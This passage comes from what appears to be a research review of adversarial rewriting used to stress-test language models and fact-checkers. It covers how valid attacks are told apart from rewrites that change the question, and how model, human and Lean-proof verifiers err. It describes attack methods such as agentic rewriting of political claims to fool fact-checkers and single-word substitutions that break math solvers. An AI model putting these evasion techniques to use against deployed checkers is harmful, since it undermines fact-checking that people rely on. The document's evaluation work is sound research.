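| Gemma, FactMix | 16.53 | 37.07 | 8.27 | 4.27 |
| Gemma, omission | 41.07 | 78.40 | 2.13 | 0.27 |

Mistral-7B has the higher raw success rate in all ten comparisons. When only valid rewrites count, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1 each lead in five. The largest reversal is with the DeSePtion style against BERT, where Mistral-7B leads 90.03% to 57.10% on raw success and GPT-4.1 leads 51.66% to 15.11% on valid success. Mistral-7B fooled BERT on 298 claims, but only 50 of those rewrites still made the original claim.

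Only the sharp reversal, on DeSePtion against BERT, is clearly beyond chance. If each pair of valid rates is treated as independent, that gap is almost 11 standard errors and no other gap exceeds about 2.4, while an appropriate threshold for ten comparisons is about 2.8. GPT-4.1 has 378 valid successes over all ten comparisons and Mistral-7B has 264, but without DeSePtion against BERT the totals are 207 and 214.

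Mistral-7B's large lead in raw success came almost entirely from invalid rewrites. With those removed, the two rewriters were about level except in one case, where GPT-4.1 was far ahead. These results don't show that the stronger model is generally the better attacker.

Mistral-7B's results with omission are the most extreme. Against Gemma, it succeeded on 294 claims (78.40%) by the raw count but only 1 (0.27%) by the valid count. This is largely because omission means leaving information out, while the validity check requires every part of the claim to survive. GPT-4.1 did little better, with 8 valid successes out of 154. It rewrote the claim that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk as "Danger UXB is a television series." The fact-checker accepted this true statement, so the attack counted as a raw success.

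The results for the two fact-checkers also fit the earlier formula for the flawed share of failures. Invalid rewrites account for 36% of GPT-4.1's raw successes against BERT and 73% against Gemma; for Mistral-7B, the shares are 80% and 91%. Gemma judged more of the original claims correctly and fell for fewer valid rewrites by either model. It also accepted more of the omissions that failed the check, which is the right response when the rewrite has become true, so Gemma loses more points for correct answers even though it is the better fact-checker.

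### Why similarity and fluency scores miss these faults

Attack papers often report a similarity score and a fluency score as evidence of quality. To measure similarity, researchers commonly use a model such as Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. For fluency, they often use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Lower perplexity suggests more natural writing.

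GPT-4.1's successful omissions against BERT had an average similarity of 0.840 to the original claims, and 94% of them were invalid. Its DeSePtion rewrites had a lower average of 0.803, but only 9.5% were invalid. Leaving out a date keeps the topic and most of the words, so the score stays high, while a roundabout description changes many words without necessarily changing the claim.

Leaving aside GPT-4.1's omissions, the combinations of rewriter and style with higher average similarity mostly had a higher share of valid rewrites. A low similarity score can therefore be a useful sign that a rewrite may be invalid, but a high score can't establish that the rewrite preserves the original claim.

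Fluency is a poorer guide to validity. In the DeSePtion style against BERT, successful rewrites by Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1 were about equally fluent, with perplexities of 35.29 and 38.61 (lower is better). Yet 83.2% of Mistral-7B's were invalid, compared with 9.5% of GPT-4.1's. Perplexity is computed without reference to the original claim, so a well-written sentence about something else can score as well as a faithful rewrite.

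Building similarity into the attack score doesn't solve the problem. The BODEGA score, which Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, set out to maximize, multiplies attack success by two similarity measures, like the score that Przybyła and colleagues used. One is an automatic measure of meaning, and the other is

1 − number of character edits / length of the longer text

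Changing 2010 to 2007 in the claim about *Reign Over Me* takes two edits in a text of 47 characters, so its character similarity is 1 − 2/47 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though the edit turns a false claim into a true one. GPT-4.1's much longer version keeps the false date but would score far lower.

An attacker can also raise such a score by accepting worse substitutes. Lewoniewski and colleagues loosened the word filter of an existing attack and doubled the number of replacements it could try. Against a BERT classifier that detects propaganda, success rose from 0.69 to 0.80 while similarity of meaning fell from 0.68 to 0.67, so the overall score rose from 0.43 to 0.49. They note that the modified attack also uses words less related to the original meaning. Some of the extra successes may be valid, but we can't tell which ones from the score.

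### How far the reversal can be trusted

Cen and colleagues also tested whether invalid rewrites succeeded because of their faults. They gave a model the original claim, the faulty rewrite and a diagnosis of the fault, and told it to restore the missing or altered facts with as few edits as possible, without correcting the claim to match the evidence. Of 40 successful invalid rewrites repaired this way, 9 still fooled the fact-checker.

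This suggests that most of the successes depended on the fault, but with only 40 cases, the share that still fool the fact-checker after repair could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. Repair also brings the text closer to the original, which the fact-checker had judged correctly, so some repairs may have removed confusing but legitimate wording along with the fault. The nine rewrites that still worked after repair show that an invalid rewrite can also expose a real weakness in the fact-checker, which would be missed if every invalid rewrite were discarded.

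In a human audit, people confirmed 80.95% of the check's positive verdicts (its precision). Errors at that rate could change the leader in eight of the table's ten comparisons. This would happen if a fifth of the leader's accepted successes were invalid and a fifth of the other rewriter's rejected ones were valid. GPT-4.1 would still lead in the DeSePtion style against BERT, by about 137 claims to 100, and Mistral-7B would still lead in the AdvAdd style against Gemma, by 20 to 11.

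In an earlier version of the paper, filtering out invalid rewrites shrank the weaker models' lead but did not reverse it. That version used a fact-checker built on Llama-3-8B and three rewriters: GPT-4, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-7B. Its validity check removed 26% to 54% of Mistral-7B's successes, depending on the style, whereas the current check removes 86% of them overall. After filtering, GPT-4 had the lowest success rate of the three in all five styles. The fact-checker, the prompts and the validity check all changed between versions, so it is unclear which change produced the reversal in the current one.

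The current results cover only two rewriters and one dataset of short factual claims, and both fact-checkers are small. With the DeSePtion style, GPT-4.1's valid success rate depended heavily on the target, at 51.66% against BERT and 7.47% against Gemma. A strong modern model might resist both rewriters.

Each rewriter also had only one attempt per claim. With up to 15 attempts, as in MaSTer, Mistral-7B's valid rates could rise considerably, but the verifier would also wrongly accept more invalid rewrites.

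In MaSTer, by contrast, the stronger rewriter, GPT-4o, had the higher counted failure rate. If GPT-4o also wrote fewer invalid questions than Qwen2.5-32B, just as GPT-4.1 wrote fewer than Mistral-7B, a perfect verifier could widen GPT-4o's lead.

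## Checking rewrites with models, people and formal proofs

If a verifier accepts a rewrite that has changed the problem, the test wrongly counts a failure against the target. If it rejects a fair rewrite that made the target fail, the test misses a real weakness. Researchers use three main kinds of check, which tend to make different mistakes.

| Check | What it tends to accept wrongly | What it tends to reject wrongly | Main cost |
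|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Subtle changes that the model overlooks | Fair rewrites that look like changes | A model call for every rewrite |
| Human readers | Faults that appear only when someone solves the problem | Fair rewrites that leave readers unsure | Skilled labor, so people usually read only a sample |
| Formal proof | Questions that software has mistranslated | Sound questions that software can't translate or prove | Computation, and the loss of most hard problems |

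### Precision, recall and MaSTer's human audit

A verifier's precision is the share of the successes it accepts that are valid, and its recall is the share of all valid successes that it accepts. To measure the precision of MaSTer's verifier, Hou and colleagues had three graduate-level annotators read the original question, the rewrite, the answer key and the target's response. A success counted as valid if at least two of them judged that the rewrite kept the original meaning and answer and that the target's answer really differed from the key.

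The annotators upheld 147 of the 150 successes that Qwen2.5-32B had accepted (98.00%) and 136 of the 150 that GPT-4o-mini had accepted (90.67%). The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, and it is why MaSTer uses Qwen2.5-32B as its verifier. In another sample with that verifier, annotators upheld 59 of 60 successes on GSM8K and 58 of 60 on MATH-500.

That is high precision for an automatic check, since people confirmed only about 81% of AtomEval's positive verdicts. Judging by the further sample alone, probably 1% to 7% of MaSTer's counted successes are flawed, too few to explain failure rates of 47% to 94% on the five smaller GSM8K targets. The flawed share could be larger for sturdier targets, and Hou and colleagues don't specify which targets' failures the annotators read.

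Precision also depends on what the verifier has to judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, gives a formula that carries over to rewrites. Take every rewrite on which the target's answer differs from the key, before the verifier has ruled on it, and let s be the share of these that are valid. Let r be the verifier's recall and w the share of invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

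precision = s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × w]

The table applies this to a single verifier with r = 0.9 and w = 0.1.

| Valid share of apparent failures (s) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |

A less careful rewriter or a more robust target lowers s. A verifier that seems excellent with a careful rewriter and a weak target could therefore be wrong half the time in another experiment, even though the verifier itself is no worse.

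The audit doesn't measure MaSTer's recall, because annotators read only the successes that the verifier had accepted. Measuring recall would also require a sample of the rejected ones. Hou and colleagues deliberately put precision first and argue that missed attacks would only mean the targets are less robust than reported. This is right for a single target, and the loop reduces the effect because the rewriter can try again after a wrong rejection. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a fair success, fifteen attempts defeat the target on 79% of questions with perfect recall and on 54% with 50% recall.

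Low recall is a bigger problem when the goal is to compare rewriters. If the verifier recognizes 90% of one rewriter's fair successes and 50% of another's, perhaps because the second changes the story more, the two would score 76% and 54% in the same example even if they were equally good attackers.

MaSTer also uses a model to decide which original questions the target answered correctly. On 400 human-judged responses, this checker had a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 95.6%, so it marked 4.4% of correct answers as wrong. If the verifier in the attack loop made this mistake at the same rate, independently on each of 15 attempts, it would record a failure on 49% of questions for a target that never erred. The human audits suggest the verifier makes this mistake far less often, since the annotators also confirmed that the target's answers were wrong.

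### Blind spots

In MaSTer's default setup, Qwen2.5-32B checks its own rewrites. A model that misreads a condition while rewriting may misread it again while checking. The audit suggests that this rarely happens on GSM8K and MATH-500. But GPT-5 wrote and checked the rewrites of the AIME 2025 problems, and Hou and colleagues report no human audit of them. Some of the strongest target's six failures could therefore be due to faulty rewrites that GPT-5 failed to catch.

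Using different models as rewriter and verifier reduces this risk but can introduce a gap in skill between them. Suppose a weak rewriter spoils 10% of its rewrites, mostly in obvious ways, and the verifier misses a tenth of the faults. One rewrite in 100 then gets through with a fault. A stronger rewriter might spoil only 4%, but so subtly that the verifier misses half, letting two in 100 through. More of the stronger model's faults then count as the target's failures, even though it writes better questions overall. This could have happened in MaSTer's GPT-4o runs.

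Verifiers differ in which flaws they detect. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used 23 language models to find writing flaws in multiple-choice questions, such as vague wording or more than one correct option, based on 19 rules from education research. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when its results were compared with 3,419 human labels. Its published scores imply that it caught about two-thirds of the flaws and that about a third of its reports were false alarms.

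Gemma 3 27B agreed with the human labels 75% of the time, but labeling every question flawless would have agreed 74% of the time. The model caught only one or two of every 100 flaws. The smaller Gemma 3 4B caught about 60%, but most of the questions it flagged were flawless. Verifiers of any size therefore need to be checked themselves. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier when most questions are flawless.

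Strong models also add new flaws when they try to fix existing ones. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B questions from TruthfulQA, along with the rules each question broke, and asked for corrected versions. By the toolkit's count, 56% to 68% of the corrected questions had a new flaw. Some of these will be false alarms, but a rewriter's second attempt needs as much checking as its first.

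Faults of this kind can make a test seem harder than it is. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test, with extra wrong options written by a language model. The toolkit found options marked wrong that were correct in 22% of its questions, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The listed answer is "zero", but one of the new options, "does not change", is also correct, and a model that picks it loses a point.

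### Several automatic checks at once

One remedy is to require several different checks to agree. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, did this while attacking automatic fact-checkers. GPT-4o rewrites a political claim up to ten times. An attempt succeeds only if the fact-checker gets the new version wrong and the rewrite passes four tests:

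1. MPNet, a sentence-similarity model, gives the two versions a score of at least 0.61.
2. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning, gives at least 0.77.
3. GPT-4o confirms that the core assertion hasn't changed.
4. GPT-4o-mini finds the text grammatical, readable and natural.

Three annotators rated 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims to set the two thresholds. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 1.0 on coherence but 0.610 on whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. No verifier can match human judgment more closely than people match one another, so some uncertainty about which rewrites are valid will remain however good the models become.

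Adding tests reduces wrong acceptances only if the tests miss different faults. It also adds wrong rejections. If four independent tests each passed 90% of fair rewrites, only 66% would pass all four. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may be lenient toward text from its own family and rely on the similarity scores as a safeguard. But AtomEval's omissions showed that a similarity score barely changes when a date is missing, so catching faults like that depends on GPT-4o judging its own rewrites.

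Some of the successful rewrites may change the meaning of the originals. They use "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals do. Bethany and colleagues treat this as a change of style, but "the senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "the senator took the money" is false.

In one defense, GPT-4o simplified each rewritten claim and removed ambiguous qualifiers before the fact-checker checked it. Against three modern fact-checkers, this cut the attack's success rate by 48% to 65%, in one case from 30.35% to 10.57%. Simpler sentences are easier to check, but some of the reduction could come from restoring the original claim. Nobody rated the actual attack outputs, so that share is unknown.

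Automatic checks are attractive because they are cheap. The whole attack, including rewriting and checking, cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and took 45 to 90 seconds.

### What people catch

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) used three human annotators to check adversarial rewrites of algorithm problems. They independently scored 480 rewrites, comparing each with its original. A rewrite got 0 if it required anything different on some input, or if it was ambiguous, incomplete or mistaken. Annotators who were unsure had to give 0, which raises precision but lowers recall. The 20 rewrites (4.2%) that got 0 by majority vote were dropped from the benchmark.

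The annotators had instructions not to solve the problems. This saves a lot of time, and comparing the versions side by side is a good way to spot a changed number or a missing condition. It works less well when a reader has to do the arithmetic to tell a fair rewrite from an impossible one. The impossible version of MaSTer's pizza problem added $1 worth of water and a $2 discount. With a $1 discount, the two additions would have canceled out and the answer would still have been two boxes.

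Doing the sum isn't always enough either, as the later audit of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions showed.

Careful reading is slow, so *FormInv* (2026) concentrates it where automatic checks are weakest. GPT-4o restated 103 mathematical theorems in up to eight ways, producing 760 items. For surface changes, computer algebra software compared the formulas where it could, and people read a 20% sample. Experts reviewed every rewrite that changed how a theorem used definitions.

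### How RePro adds formal proof

*RePro* replaces part of this judgment with proof. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks every step. Its rewrites are neutral, and they change the numbers as well as the story. Each goes through five steps:

1. **Rewriting.** Alibaba's Qwen3-MAX writes a new problem with the same mathematical structure and the same type of answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem.
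2. **Screening.** Qwen3-MAX rejects problems that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. **Translation.** A smaller model turns the problem into a Lean statement, including a proposed answer. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, and Qwen3-MAX compares it with the problem three times. One objection is enough to reject it.
4. **Proof.** Another small model tries to prove the statement, with up to three attempts. Lean accepts or rejects each proof.
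5. **Matching.** A language model copies the answer from the proof without calculating anything, and a further check confirms that this is the quantity the problem asks for.

In one example, James buys two 50-page notebooks for $5, and the question is how many cents each page cost. In the rewrite, a student pays $16 for four 80-sheet sketchbooks. The Lean statement divides 16 × 100 cents by 4 × 80 sheets and sets the result equal to 5. If the proposed answer had been 6, no proof would exist and the problem would have been discarded.

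The paper reports that 100% of the reference answers *RePro* keeps are correct. For the three earlier rewriting methods, the figure is 87.10% to 95.14% on GSM8K and 79.99% to 87.36% on MATH. The earlier methods also made errors on the problems *RePro* could handle, where 80.65% to 96.77% of their reference answers were correct on GSM8K and 86.88% to 89.23% on MATH, so an easier selection of problems doesn't explain the difference.

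The 100% covers only answers that passed the filter, and the paper defines a correct answer as one that passes. Human auditors provide independent support. They read 600 rewrites from each of the four methods without seeing the automatic verdicts, and found no fault in the 600 from *RePro*. This puts the true rate of faults below about 0.5% if the auditors missed nothing. They agreed with the software on all three criteria for all 2,400 rewrites. Arithmetic problems leave less room for interpretation than political claims, but such complete agreement is rare, and the paper doesn't report how many people judged each item.

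### Better rewriters produce more verified questions

The same pipeline gives some of the most direct evidence on whether stronger rewriters write better questions. On GSM8K, 88.31% of questions led to a verified rewrite with Qwen3-MAX, 68.55% with Qwen3-32B and 58.87% with Qwen3-8B. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 248 questions. If the sample was that size, Qwen3-MAX leads Qwen3-32B by about 5.5 standard errors, and Qwen3-32B leads Qwen3-8B by about 2.3, so the ordering is unlikely to be due to chance. MATH shows a similar trend at every level of difficulty.

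The comparison is flawed because the same model rewrote and screened the questions. Qwen3-8B may have written worse questions or rejected more good ones, so the yield does not measure the share of valid rewrites. With one proof attempt per question, Qwen3-MAX's yield was 76.21%, leaving 59 questions without a verified rewrite. Two more attempts on the same rewrites produced proofs for 30 of those 59, so at least half of the first rejections were prover errors.

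Some rejections were due to formatting rather than mathematics. When the pipeline used another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, more than 94% of its failed proofs contained stray formatting marks that made the text unreadable to Lean.

Despite these reservations, the results make it likely that a more capable rewriter produces more usable questions when its task is to preserve the problem. They are weaker evidence about a rewriter whose task is to make a target model fail, because searching for a confusing version favors rewrites that risk changing the meaning.

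### What the verified rewrites did to accuracy

Verified rewrites lowered some models' scores. On the three easiest of MATH's five levels, Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1, 12.0 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy at every level, by up to 15.1 points. Other models improved, often because the rewrite stated a condition more clearly than the original.

Wrong answer keys can't explain much of these losses, so the losses are better evidence of a real effect than a drop on unchecked rewrites would be. But something other than fragility may explain them. New numbers change the answer, so the target model has to do a different calculation and loses any advantage it had from memorizing the original answer. MaSTer, by contrast, is supposed to keep the answer and the relevant numbers the same.

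### What a proof can't guarantee

Lean guarantees that the proof fits the formal statement, but it can't detect a statement that mistranslates the question. If the translator had written 50 sheets per sketchbook instead of 80, Lean would have accepted a proof that each sheet cost 8 cents. *RePro* relies on Qwen3-MAX to catch such errors. The three comparisons run at temperature 0, so they will usually agree and add less protection than they seem to.

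A proof also doesn't reveal that a problem makes no sense. One of the earlier methods produced a problem in which a week has eight days and asked for the number of hours. Lean would confirm that 8 × 24 is 192. Contradictory conditions are worse, because in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could accept a proof of any answer. The screening step is meant to catch these cases, but it depends on the same model that wrote the problem.

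The largest cost is the loss of hard problems.

| Source of problems | Share with a verified rewrite |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% |
| MATH, level 1 | 92.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 75.8% |
| MATH, level 3 | 73.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | 57.1% |
| MATH, level 5 | 33.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% |

None of the 30 AIME problems passed the pipeline's checks. The provers had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and AI systems have since produced Lean proofs of far harder results, so this limit reflects the chosen tools more than the method. But the published pipeline is least able to check the problems on which strong target models still make mistakes.

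In principle, researchers could check MaSTer's rewrites the same way. The answer isn't supposed to change, so they could translate each rewrite into Lean and try to prove that the original answer still holds. But the translator is also a language model, so wording that confuses the target may also confuse the translator. The filter would then reject many of the fair attacks that the test is meant to find.

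### Rewrites that change nothing

All of these checks test whether a rewrite changes the question too much. They miss rewrites that change too little, since an exact copy of the question would pass every test of meaning.

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found this fault in their own software. They were testing whether small edits to five safety benchmarks affected the scores of two 7B models. One rule was supposed to restructure sentences, but it acted only on certain phrases, so it left 57% to 93% of the items unchanged, depending on the benchmark.

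Unchanged items make a model look stable. If accuracy fell by 20 points on the altered questions, the drop across all items would be 8.6 points under a rule that left 57% of them unchanged, and 1.4 points under one that left 93% unchanged.

Another fault, which affected two of the benchmarks, was harder to see. The software altered the format of the questions, and a check of the edited text found only 0.2% and 1.8% of items unchanged. But the scoring program built its own version of each question and ignored the edits, so the models always received the original text. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the original with the exact text that reaches the model, and propose that fewer than 20% of items should be unchanged, a threshold they describe as a practical choice. The comparison takes very little computation, since it only tests whether two texts are identical.

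MaSTer runs the target at temperature 0, so a copied question will almost never cause a failure, but it still uses up one of the 15 attempts. A rewriter that often returns near copies would therefore cause few failures and score very well on validity, as Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged paraphrases in Yu and colleagues' study suggest.

A validity rate is more informative alongside a measure of how much the rewriter changed. Annotators for *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* recorded both. They scored a faithful rewrite as a 1 if it stayed close to the original and a 2 if it substantially changed the wording, scenario or structure, and most of the rewrites got a 2.

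## When a valid rewrite is a harder question

A rewrite can keep every condition and the same answer but take more work to solve than the original. MaSTer's rewriter has instructions to add complexity, but no part of the loop measures difficulty.

Hou and colleagues print several successful rewrites, all aimed at LLaMA-3.2-1B, that show how the extra work gets in.

- **Irrelevant detail.** Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question asks for the total. The original takes 25 words. The rewrite takes 68 and brings in groceries, fuel costs and discounts. The target adds the $60 to the $500 and answers $560 instead of $940.
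- **An extra step.** Kyle pays $19.50 for a book after a 25% discount, and the question asks for the original price. In the rewrite, the manager hints at further discounts, and the solver has to assume that only the advertised one applied. The target takes another 25% off and answers $14.63 instead of $26.
- **Tangled wording.** John spends half an hour a day on each of ten dogs. The rewrite moves "each dog" to the end of a longer sentence, and the target answers 3.5 hours a week instead of 35. The new sentence can also mean half an hour for all the dogs together, so this rewrite may be ambiguous as well as harder.

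### The vase and the 16 glasses

In one MaSTer problem, Kylar is buying 16 glasses, and every second glass costs $3 instead of $5. Four targets failed it after the rewriter added a vase and told them to ignore it. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a target now has one more price to set aside and one more instruction to follow.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the increased complexity triggered all four failures. Only LLaMA-3-8B's mistake, adding the vase to the bill, clearly comes from the text the rewrite added. Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B mishandled the discount. They may have failed the original problem too, because the search found this rewrite while attacking the DeepSeek model, and the other models received it afterwards.

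The DeepSeek model solved the original problem but misread "every second glass" in the rewrite, although the phrase appears in both versions. *MSCR* (Sun, Dai and Ye, 2026), which presents a method that changes one word at a time, reports a failure on the same problem without the vase. After a stray underscore was added before "to" in the first sentence, a larger DeepSeek model, with 32B parameters, charged $5 for the first glass and $3 for each of the other 15, for a total of $50. The underscore adds nothing to work out, so the phrase seems to be a weak spot for these models, and the vase may have mattered only because it changed the text. The error on the vase version is therefore better evidence of fragility, or of a chance error, than of added load.

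Researchers could separate these explanations by deleting the vase and the instruction to ignore it, keeping the rest of the new wording, and asking each target several more times. If LLaMA-3-8B recovered and the DeepSeek model didn't, the vase caused only LLaMA-3-8B's failure.

### Whether a distracted solver has failed

Even when a distractor clearly causes an error, people can disagree about what the error means.

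On one view, the rewrite is a fully valid test of robustness. Real requests often include irrelevant details, and a solver that can calculate the price of 16 glasses should still be able to do so when someone mentions a vase. The rewrite requires no new mathematics and even makes clear which item to ignore. Shi and colleagues' early test with irrelevant sentences rests on this idea.

The opposing view is that picking out the relevant facts is a separate skill, which the original question hardly tested. A model that fails the rewrite may be weak at that skill even though its arithmetic is stable. On this view, the rewrite is a different and harder test, so a lower score on it does not show a loss of robustness.

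Both sides can accept that LLaMA-3-8B made a real mistake, but they disagree about whether the original score is a fair baseline. This disagreement matters most when comparing rewriters. A rewriter that adds three distractors may cause more failures than one that adds a single distractor, without finding any weakness the other missed. For that comparison, I think the second view is safer. It also fits the definition of fragility used here, which covers only rewrites that are no harder than the original.

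Some failures count under either view. One of MaSTer's rewrites is based on an MMLU computer science question about the value of x << 3 in Python when x is 1. The rewrite adds that the operation multiplies the number by 2 raised to the power of the shift, which nearly gives away the answer, 8. The target had answered the shorter original correctly but chose 16 on the rewrite. The rewrite is longer, but it is hard to argue that it requires more knowledge or steps.

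Training results don't settle the matter. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 3,678 MaSTer rewrites with correct solutions, and its failure rate fell from 64.00 to 50.67, a drop of about 3.3 standard errors. The model may have learned to ignore distractors, or the solutions, which the stronger Qwen2.5-32B wrote, may have improved its arithmetic generally. Training a second copy on ordinary GSM8K problems would help distinguish these explanations.

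### Rewrites designed to be harder

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to rewrite competition problems into harder ones, using a measure of difficulty from item response theory, a branch of educational testing.

The theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

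1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

When a test taker's ability θ equals a question's difficulty d, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A question that even able test takers get wrong gets a high d, and a test taker who answers such questions correctly gets a high θ.

The test takers here were 35 language models, which answered 2,000 hard mathematics questions. Li and colleagues added 400 simulated test takers to make the estimates more stable. They then trained a small network to predict from the text alone which of two questions is harder. It scored about 72%, where guessing would score 50%, so it is a rough guide. During training, the rewriter received one reward when this network rated its version harder than the original and another when GPT-5-mini judged the version correct.

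The finished rewriter, RIDE-8B, produced new versions of 40 problems from AMC-23 and 30 from AIME-24, two American competitions. Averaged over 26 models and both sets, performance fell by 21.73% in relative terms, or about 8 percentage points. Small counts exaggerate some of the relative drops. GPT-3.5-turbo's 66.70% drop on AIME-24 comes from solving one problem instead of three. GPT-5 went from 28 solved problems to 26 on AIME-24 and lost nothing on AMC-23, while three models each solved one more AIME problem than before.

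Li and colleagues take the drop as a sign of limited robustness and the smaller losses of proprietary models as a sign of more. Their own Rasch model gives a simpler explanation. If all questions start out equally difficult, each becomes one unit harder, and no model is fragile, accuracy changes as follows.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 7 | 8% |
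| 73% | 50% | 23 | 32% |
| 50% | 27% | 23 | 46% |
| 27% | 12% | 15 | 56% |

Weaker models lose a far larger share of their score simply because the questions are harder for every model. The published results are similar. On AIME-24, the 13 models that started above 50% fell on average from 80% to 75%, a relative drop of 6%. The 13 that started below 50% fell from 22% to 11%, a relative drop of 49%. On the Rasch scale, the two falls are roughly 0.3 and 0.8 units. The remaining difference could reflect fragility in the weaker models, but with 30 problems it could also be noise.

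The 21.73% figure measures how models do on a harder test that resembles the old one, so I wouldn't call it fragility. Chance errors don't seem to explain it either, since the two models that got up to eight tries per problem still did notably worse on the rewrites. To find fragility in such data, researchers would have to look for models whose scores fall more than the shared rise in difficulty predicts.

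The rewrites may also change the answer, which MaSTer forbids. In an example from the training data that RIDE-8B produced, someone repeatedly draws 10 marbles from a bag of 100 and wants a 95% chance of having seen them all. The original answer is 76 draws. The new version asks for 99%, tells the solver which two approximations to use, and has the answer 93. An exact calculation gives 88, so 93 is correct only if the solver uses those approximations. The new version isn't obviously harder, because naming the method also tells the solver how to start.

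Li and colleagues had GPT-5 remove test problems that were unsolvable or had wrong answers, and people with at least a bachelor's degree then corrected the rest. This is more checking than most automatic pipelines do, but they don't report how many problems were rejected or corrected, and competition mathematics can be too hard for a graduate. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. A model used as a filter tends to keep the questions on which it agrees with the answer key, which could inflate GPT-5's score.

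### Changing a single word

An obvious way to try to avoid making a question harder is to make only very small edits. For each word in a question, *MSCR* collects possible replacements from three sources: the words nearest to it in the target model's own vocabulary, its synonyms in the WordNet dictionary, and the words that BERT predicts in its place. The attack tries them in turn until the target gives a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the drop in accuracy ranged from 18.80 points for the 32B DeepSeek model to 49.89 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which fell from 85.90 to 36.01.

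Such edits leave little room for extra steps, but they can still change the meaning. Sun and colleagues describe the altered questions as highly consistent with the originals. The method filters replacements by how similar or probable the words are, but no step checks whether the whole question still has the same answer. A second model, Qwen3-max-preview, only confirms that the target's answer to the altered question is wrong.

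One published example of a successful attack changes the correct answer. In the original question, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%, so he makes $70,000. The attack changes "by 150%" to "to 150%", which makes the house worth $120,000 and leaves Josh with a $10,000 loss. Gemma 3 27B answered $65,000, which is probably wrong for the altered question too, but that question no longer tests whether the model can still find the original answer.

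The transfer results suggest that the rewrites often changed the correct answer. Sun and colleagues gave o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, the questions altered to defeat Gemma 3 27B. Gemma had lost 20.31 points on GSM8K, and o3 lost 15.88. If only the questions on which the attack succeeded differed from the originals, o3 failed roughly 78% of them. A lowercase letter or a stray underscore rarely makes a strong model fail that often, but when a rewrite changes the correct answer, any solver that reads the question correctly is marked wrong.

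Chance errors could also explain some of the drop, because the targets ran at temperature 0.6 and the attack can try many rewrites of each question. A 40-word question with five candidates per word allows 200 attempts. A target that made a random error once in 1,000 attempts would fail 18% of such questions. The 32B DeepSeek model failed 20% of the questions it had originally solved, but *MSCR* has no control that repeats the original question equally often, so it can't show how many of those failures were due to chance.

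### Plain paraphrases

Paraphrasing questions without searching for wordings that make a model fail avoids the problem of repeated attempts. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each question five times. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five stayed about level and one improved. For 15% to 30% of questions, models gave more than one answer across the original question and its five paraphrases.

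The losses were modest. Average accuracy was about 0.58 on the originals and 0.54 on the paraphrases, although the two averages may cover slightly different sets of questions. The models' ranking hardly changed. With so many questions, even a small loss is enough to put a model among the 28, so the count shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Lunardi and colleagues argue that their paraphrases leave difficulty unchanged because they keep the intent and reasoning of each question. This is plausible for most of the paraphrases, but nobody checked them by hand. Lunardi and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Many multiple-choice questions are fragments that the right option completes, and HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, consists of passages for the tested model to continue. If GPT-4o mini invented an ending, the listed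 options could fit badly. Even neutral rewrites can therefore contain some harder or spoiled questions, though probably far fewer than a rewriter trying to cause errors would produce.

### Rewriting that helps

Rewording can also raise accuracy. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) have a model reword questions it answers inconsistently. The model answers each question twice. If the answers differ, it tries two more times, and if those answers also differ, it simplifies the question and solves the new version once.

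On the OlympiadBench questions that reached this last stage, rewriting turned a wrong answer into a right one in 31.0% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 2.8%. A different rewriting instruction, to make implicit conditions explicit without shortening anything, corrected the answer in 29.4% of cases and made it wrong in 1.4%. Trying the original wording again would have helped less. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B, the model answered 4.1% of such questions correctly when it retried the original and 27.8% when it was given a rewritten version.

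Part of the gain may come from the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, since a clearer question could let the model finish within the limit. With twice the limit, the whole method's advantage over a single attempt on OlympiadBench shrank from 15.5 points to 6.6.

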